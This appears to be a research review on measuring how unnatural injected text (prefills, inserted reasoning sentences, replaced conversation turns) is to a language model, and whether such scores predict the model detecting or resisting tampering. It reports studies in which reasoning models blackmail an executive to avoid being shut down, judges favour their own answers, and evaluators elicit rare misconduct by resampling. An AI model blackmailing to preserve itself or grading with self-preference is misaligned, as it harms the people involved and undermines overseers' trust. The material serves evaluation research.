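*SuperBPE* (2025) explains the cause with a toy model trained on the strings AA, AB and BB in equal numbers. Suppose AB is a single token, while the other two strings each take two. Of the strings that begin with A, half continue with B. But in the training data the token A is only followed by another A, because the tokeniser always encodes AB as one token. If the evaluator prefills A, the model will always continue with A.

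*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Llama-3.2-1B with the phrase "natural language processing". After "natural language", the model gave the token " processing" a probability of 0.788, or 0.24 nats. The tokeniser split the shortened word " processin" into " process" and "in", which together had a probability of 0.0000135, or 11.2 nats. The model then gave the missing "g" a probability of 0.002. It had learned that the complete word is always one token, so the separate pieces were evidence that the next letter was not "g".

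A cut inside a word can therefore account for most of a short prefill's score. The model's own 10-token openings average about 3 nats in total. If one ended with the token " processing", cutting off the final letter would raise the total to about 14 nats and the mean per token from 0.30 to 1.27, although the model would very likely have written the whole word. The cut also changes how the model continues, so an evaluator could mistake the effect of a tokenisation fault for a reaction to the injected text.

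A trailing space causes the same problem. In most vocabularies, a word's token includes the space before it. If a prefill ends in a space, the model must continue with a token that doesn't start with one, which it would rarely use there. In English, the evaluator can avoid both problems by ending the prefill after a complete word, with no trailing space.

This rule fails in languages and formats where tokens run across word boundaries. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. The range was 3% to 38% for boundaries between the parts of German compound words. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for most tokenisers. For example, "):" is often a single token, so a prefill that ends in ")" makes the colon less likely.

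In a test of the consequences, models had to repeat a sentence, given the start of the repetition, which ended after a complete word but partway through a token. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the prompt stopped at the previous token boundary, and the correct continuation typically got about a thousandth of the probability, a loss of roughly 7 nats. Larger models did no better and often did worse. The task is artificial, but the answer was in the prompt, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

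**Token healing** removes one or more tokens from the end of the prefill, then lets the model generate only continuations that begin with the removed text. If the prefill ends in " processin", the model could then choose " processing". Xu and colleagues found that token healing had mixed results. Exact methods calculate probabilities for text or bytes by considering all the token sequences that could cover the prefill. They raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100%.

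The score needs a similar repair. An evaluator can stop at the last safe token boundary and add up the probabilities of all the next tokens that begin with the leftover characters. For " processin", that sum includes the probability of " processing", so it is at least 0.788 and the surprisal is at most 0.24 nats instead of 11.2. This takes little compute when the full distribution is available, but it leaves out continuations that spell the leftover characters with several tokens.

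If the evaluator cuts the baseline samples to a fixed number of tokens, they will always end at a token boundary, so they won't reveal the fault. A better check is to encode the prefill together with a plausible continuation and see whether the prefill's tokens stay the same.

Joins in the middle of a conversation seem to cause less trouble. Dong and Qin looked at places in mathematics solutions where a calculator's result follows the model's text. Encoding the two parts together instead of separately changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 joins. Each time, the tokeniser had merged an equals sign with a decimal point or minus sign.

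### Keeping the token IDs

If the model wrote the text, the evaluator can avoid retokenising it by saving the token IDs, the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary. vLLM 0.10.2 and later versions return the IDs of both the prompt and the reply if the caller sets `return_token_ids` to true. Hugging Face's rule is to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Software can still decode a reply to find a tool call, while the evaluator keeps the saved IDs as the record of what the model wrote.

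*ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that also saves each token's log-probability and encodes only new messages, such as tool output. *Polar* (2026) applies the principle to existing agent programs by copying the model's tokens from the server's responses as they pass through. An evaluator can likewise save the tokens of baseline samples, and those of a genuine transcript before editing it. For the edited sample, the evaluator then keeps 199 of the original IDs and encodes only the replacement word, with its leading space.

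The saved IDs are the tokens the model wrote. It may read different tokens in later turns because the server encodes the earlier turns again. In the worked example, the model would write the word as two tokens but read it as one in the next turn. The evaluator should score the saved IDs to measure how natural the text is, but feed the model the re-encoded text to reproduce its context in deployment.

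Some services don't return token IDs. The interfaces that Chatzi and colleagues used for Claude, Gemini and one of the GPT models returned only the text and the number of tokens. A count that differs from the canonical one shows that the model used another split, but a matching count doesn't show that it used the canonical split, because different splits can have the same number of tokens, as H|AVING and HAV|ING do.

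Other texts have no token IDs that the evaluator can use, either because a person typed them, like the handwritten line, or because they came from a model with a different vocabulary. The canonical sequence is the sensible default for these texts because it matches the model's training and is what a server would produce from the text. If one rare word determines the score, the evaluator can also score a few other splits of that word and add their probabilities to that of the canonical split. This can only lower the text's surprisal, so it can clear a flagged text but can't cause a new false alarm.

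## Whether the score predicts how the model reacts

Evaluators mostly want an off-policy score as a warning that the model will treat the injected text as foreign. That could show in three ways:

- **Detection:** the model says, when someone asks, that it did not write the text.
- **Resistance:** the model turns away from the text's direction, for example by choosing indie games after a prefill that praises blockbusters.
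- **Changed behaviour:** the model later acts differently from how it would have acted after writing a text with the same meaning itself.

A model can report likely tampering when asked about it, but not mention it when simply continuing the conversation. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a casual conversation about crime near an address in Virginia contained a formal, list-like turn written by GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about that turn, it put the probability of tampering at 85%. When they only asked it to continue the conversation, it didn't mention tampering or object, and it wrote in the injected turn's formal style.

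The evidence on whether a score predicts any of these reactions is indirect. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Macar and colleagues report log-probability or perplexity for their injected texts.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 flagged and what it resisted

Wang and colleagues started with 1,527 trivial either-or questions. They avoided serious topics because a model might refuse to continue a harmful text even if it hadn't noticed that someone else wrote it. They put each question to a model in seven phrasings and kept the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Then they injected text that argued for the model's preferred option or for the other one. A judge model decided whether the final answer went against the injected text, and the tested model had to say whether all its earlier text was its own.

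Here are Opus 4.5's results when the text argued for the option it didn't prefer:

| Injected text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of the reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 flagged none of its own untampered responses. But it followed about four-fifths of the answer openings it flagged, and it resisted many earlier turns it claimed as its own.

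Detection accuracy and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across all models, types of injection and directions. If each combination contributes one data point, the 95% interval with 48 points runs from about −0.21 to 0.36. Four of the eight models almost never flagged anything, which also limits how strong the correlation could be.

Within a single model, the link can be stronger. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the reasoning prefills overall. The figures above imply that it resisted roughly 69% of those it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. Resistance may partly explain detection, because the researchers asked about authorship after the model had answered. For half of the earlier turns it flagged, Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction, typically between that turn and its new answer.

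Detection also depends on what the model is asked. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the tampered reasoning instead of 35%. In a separate test, 14 models only had to continue conversations that contained a replaced turn, and each mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. The surprisals of an injected text don't depend on what the evaluator asks afterwards, so a score can at best rank texts by how likely the model is to flag them when asked one particular question.

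### Wording affects detection, preference affects resistance

To separate wording from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the injected texts without changing the option they argued for. For Opus 4.5, this rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a 35% detection rate to about 70%. Arguing for the less preferred option multiplied the odds by only 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded mainly to wording. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no effect on detection, but arguing for the less preferred option multiplied the odds by 3.7.

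Direction was the main factor in resistance in all eight models, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32. This is partly due to the measure, since a model is unlikely to turn away from a text that argues for its own preference. The small and inconsistent effects of foreign wording on resistance are more informative.

Surprisal rises with both foreign wording and unlikely content, so a score based on it mixes the two. The paper's closest measure of likelihood comes from an additional test on content. The researchers included questions that Opus 4.5 had not answered consistently and grouped them by how many of its seven answers agreed. If the model picks one option six times and the other once, the rarer option has an estimated probability of 1/7, or a surprisal of 1.9 nats. With a four-to-three split, the rarer option's surprisal is 0.85 nats. Resistance rose steeply with agreement while detection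 stayed flat, so this rough estimate of the content's likelihood predicted only resistance.

The best aggregator may therefore depend on the reaction. Foreign style probably adds some surprisal to many tokens, which raises the mean. An unlikely option may add most of its surprisal at the token that names it, which raises the maximum. If so, the mean would predict detection better and the maximum would predict resistance better. These experiments don't test that.

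Making the injected text more like the model's own writing lowered detection. When Opus 4.5 wrote the injected texts with five of its ordinary answers as examples, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for answer openings and earlier turns. Resistance fell less. The examples presumably also lowered the texts' surprisal, so the result is consistent with the score predicting detection.

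Very strange text doesn't always trigger detection. The researchers had some injected texts rewritten in pirate dialect, in capitals with many exclamation marks, or in a cutesy internet style. All three styles would probably get high scores under any chat model. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% to 93% of each. Gemma 3 27B flagged 33% of the pirate texts, 1% of the texts in capitals and 96% of the cutesy ones. DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none of the first two and 7.5% of the last. A threshold that predicts detection in one model may therefore not work for another. These styles may also draw a model into role-play, which makes the rates hard to compare with the main results.

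Some cues have little to do with how likely the words are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the coding attempt had succeeded. The score captures other cues, such as the hidden tags that Inspect added to some transcripts, only if the evaluator counts those tokens. When Opus 4.5 flagged tampered reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking tag. A score that skips the tag would miss this cue. But the untampered responses printed for this condition contain the same tag, and Opus 4.5 flagged none of its untampered responses, so the tag can't be the only reason it flagged the tampered ones.

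A score can also measure naturalness accurately and still fail to detect tampering. In the test with replaced turns, models estimated the probability that a given turn came from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it usually rated the replacements as less suspicious than the originals. This may be because the replacements, which came from modern chat models, were more natural to GPT-4.1 Mini than the originals, which came from public datasets and not from the model under test. An off-policy score computed with GPT-4.1 Mini might have been wrong in the same way.

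### Sentences inserted into a model's reasoning

Macar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how behaviour changes. In one of their scenarios, an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Reasoning models sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the models' written reasoning and measured how the blackmail rate changed. They did the same for whistleblowing.

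They took sentences from four sources: handwritten text, other models, the same model in a different context, and what they call resampling. In resampling, they let the model continue from the same point many times and kept a sentence with the intended meaning. Only the resampled sentences count as on-policy.

The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail completely. An evaluator who used only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that doubts hardly influence the model.

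The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately after each insertion:

| Scenario and local effect | Handwritten | Other model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Blackmail: sentence acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
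| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |
| Whistleblowing: sentence acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than the others. They differed more in how often the model ignored them. The model's immediate reaction is a poor guide to its later behaviour, since off-policy sentences often changed the plan for a few lines but had little effect on the final decision. This may be because the model soon returned to its earlier reasoning.

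The same model's sentences from other contexts did no better than handwritten ones, so fit with the context seems to matter more than authorship. This supports scoring each sentence in its actual context, but it doesn't show that the score would predict the effect, because Macar and colleagues classify sentences by source and don't report how likely they were. A short handwritten sentence such as "But I'm not sure" could easily be on-policy.

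If a handwritten sentence and a resampled one had the same tokens in the same place, the model would react to them the same way, because it has no other information about where they came from. The difference in its reactions must therefore come from their content. Resampled sentences may respond more specifically to the preceding thought. For example, one dismisses the plan just before it as speculative.

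In one experiment, an agent with access to log-probabilities wrote sentences to insert, but they still worked less well than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. That would count against using the sum or mean of token log-probabilities as the score, but without the sentences' log-probabilities it is unclear whether the agent found likely sentences at all. It may also have chosen bland sentences, which are likely in many contexts and change little.

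The pattern was different in mathematics, where models ignored 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the largest average local effect, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Whether a sentence is on-policy may therefore predict different things in different tasks.

### Perplexity and self-recognition

Related research has found that models often favour their own answers when they grade text. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this bias in eight models and found that it was strong in GPT-4. Compared with human evaluators, the models gave higher ratings to texts with lower perplexity, whether or not the models had written them. The researchers concluded that models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar.

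*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. If it did, self-preference should disappear among answers with similar perplexity. The paper sorts answers into four groups by their perplexity under each judge. In the lowest-perplexity group, the self-preference ratio (above 1 if a judge favours its own answers) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark.

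The health figure is barely above 1, and a band containing a quarter of all answers is wide, so a judge's own answers may still have lower perplexity than the others in it. The ratio also depended on whether the judge recognised its answers. On the coding benchmark, it was 1.88 for answers the judge correctly identified as its own.

Favouring a text is also different from claiming to have written it. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found perplexity to be a poor predictor of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's explicit judgements of authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's activations that could push those judgements either way.

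Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that both findings can be right because the implicit recognition that lowers a model's entropy on its own text is closely related to perplexity, while explicit reports about authorship use a different mechanism. They tested the claim about explicit reports by editing what a model had stored about the user's prompt.

### Swapping the model's memory of the prompt

A transformer's key-value cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey edited this cache in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the eight pairs of open and specific prompts from their haggis experiment. The model had to answer, then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

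In one test, the model answered the open prompt freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the cache entries for the user's words with entries from the specific prompt, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. This happened in all eight subject areas, though not with every choice of when to make the swap.

The reverse test prefilled the answer to the open prompt with a few words about the specific topic. It covered the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, and the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Swapping in the cache entries from the matching specific prompt lowered this to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

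The swap changed the model's verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. By then the model had already processed the answer, so the answer's token surprisals were the same with and without the swap. The model seems to compare the answer with a topic it had planned while reading the prompt.

The researchers also split the effect of the swap into the part inside the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy and the part outside them. Applying only the inside part left the verdict unchanged, and applying only the outside part reproduced the full effect.

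This is good evidence that surprise didn't cause the verdict in these tests, but a score could still predict it. An answer about haggis is surprising after the open prompt and expected after the specific one, and the model is more likely to report a prefill after the open prompt. The prediction could fail if an answer uses odd words about the planned topic, because it might get a high score and still escape detection. The experiment also covers only one model and short, simple prompts, and it doesn't explain why judges prefer familiar text.

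### Rare conduct and unnatural wording

Evaluators often inject text because the conduct it shows is too rare to observe otherwise. Such text is unlikely by definition, so filtering by score may remove the cases the evaluation is meant to test. Suppose a model writes a threatening email in one transcript out of 10,000. An evaluator who discards everything above the 99th percentile of the model's own scores has a false-positive rate of only 1%, but that 1% could include every threatening email.

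The surprisal of such a text has two parts. Let C be the set of all texts that show the conduct. For any text x in C,

−ln P(x) = −ln P(C) − ln P(x | C)

The first term measures how rare the conduct is, and the second measures how unusual this text is among texts that show it. If the conduct occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the first term is 9.2 nats for every threatening email, however closely its wording matches the model's.

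This matters more in short texts. With the usual variance of 0.5 per token, 9.2 extra nats equal 4.1 standard deviations for a 10-token prefill, 0.9 for a 200-token text and 0.3 for a 2,000-token one. A length-adjusted threshold on the mean would therefore reject most short prefills that show the conduct, but the conduct would barely affect whether a long transcript is rejected.

The worst-token score depends on where the 9.2 nats fall. If nearly all of them fall on the word that turns a polite email into a threat, the email's score exceeds 8.7 nats, a level that only 1% of genuine 200-token samples reach. For conduct that occurs once in a million transcripts, the first term is 13.8 nats, about the same as the surprisal of the replaced word in the edited sample, so the worst-token score can't distinguish a rare decision from a clumsy edit.

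Filtering could also bias the remaining sample. Opus 4.5 resisted more when its own preference was more consistent, so removing high-scoring texts would probably leave a larger share of cases where the model is nearly indifferent. The evaluation would then underestimate its resistance.

Serious content doesn't necessarily help a model detect injected text. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 331 items on ethics and topics such as power-seeking and deception. Opus 4.5's resistance to reasoning prefills rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced detection accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered text) fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When it objected explicitly, it blamed the question or called the injected answer its own mistake.

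Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of longer agent transcripts that showed serious misconduct. But the researchers had no transcripts of comparable misconduct that the model had produced itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown those too. Such controls are hard to collect because such misconduct is rare.

### Writing rare conduct in the model's own words

The best reply to the rarity problem is that rare conduct can still have natural wording. Evaluators can achieve this by using example answers, as Wang and colleagues do, or by resampling in stages. Suppose the threatening email requires four steps, and the model takes each one time in ten. The evaluator samples continuations until the model takes the first step, keeps that continuation, and does the same for the other three steps. This takes about 40 continuations on average, whereas sampling complete attempts would take about 10,000.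 The model has then written every sentence in its actual context, although the complete path is still as rare as before.

An evaluator can partly isolate the effect of wording on the score by comparing the injected text with samples that show the same conduct, rather than with ordinary samples. The evaluator can get these by resampling or by instructing the model to write them, and then scores all the texts in the original context, without the instruction. The term −ln P(C) is the same for every text in C, so it cancels out.

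For example, suppose ordinary 200-token samples average 60 nats, samples with the same conduct as the injected text average 70, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10. If the injected text has 95 nats, it is 3.5 standard deviations above the ordinary samples but 2.5 above the matched ones. The 2.5 difference is better evidence of unnatural wording.

The evaluator doesn't need to know P(C) but does have to define C, which is hard because conduct and wording overlap. The threats "I will tell your wife" and "people may find out" differ in severity as well as phrasing. Samples written under an instruction may also differ from the model's unprompted misconduct. Resampling avoids that problem but takes a lot of compute if even one step is very rare.

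### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares several aggregators on the same injected texts to see which best predicts detection, resistance and changed behaviour. This experiment would need texts whose content and wording vary independently. For each question, the evaluator could prepare texts for and against the model's preference, each in four versions: resampled in context, written by the same model elsewhere, reworded by another model, and handwritten. The texts should also vary in length, because the aggregators differ most in how they handle length. The model's untampered answers would serve as controls.

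The evaluator would then compute the sum, mean, maximum, standardised excess, rank among the model's own samples and log-ratio to a reference model, all from the same tokens at temperature 1. To measure detection, the evaluator would need to phrase the authorship question in several ways, because one phrasing could favour a particular score by chance. To measure resistance, the evaluator could use the same kind of judge as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

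Measuring changed behaviour requires comparing two sets of continuations, one after the handwritten injected text and one after a resampled text with the same meaning. If the model blackmails someone in 40 of 100 continuations after the injected text and in 10 of 100 after the resampled one, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. The experiment would need such a comparison for every text, so this outcome takes the most compute to measure.

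For detection and resistance, AUROC would show how well each score separates texts that trigger the reaction from texts that don't. With 300 texts in the first group and 600 in the second, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences of 0.05 between scores should be visible, especially because all the scores apply to the same texts. The analysis should also include a check of whether adding a score improves a prediction based on length and direction alone. Without this check, the sum could appear to work only because the model reacts more to longer texts.

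Part of this can be done with existing material. Wang and colleagues released their injected texts and the models' untampered answers, and three of the eight models they tested have open weights: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Anyone who can run those models could score the texts and compare the scores with the models' resistance. Detection is harder to study this way because the three models almost never flagged ordinary injected text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is a better candidate for studying detection, since it detected some short prefills in Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests. The Claude models showed the clearest sensitivity to wording, but only Anthropic could run the experiment on them.
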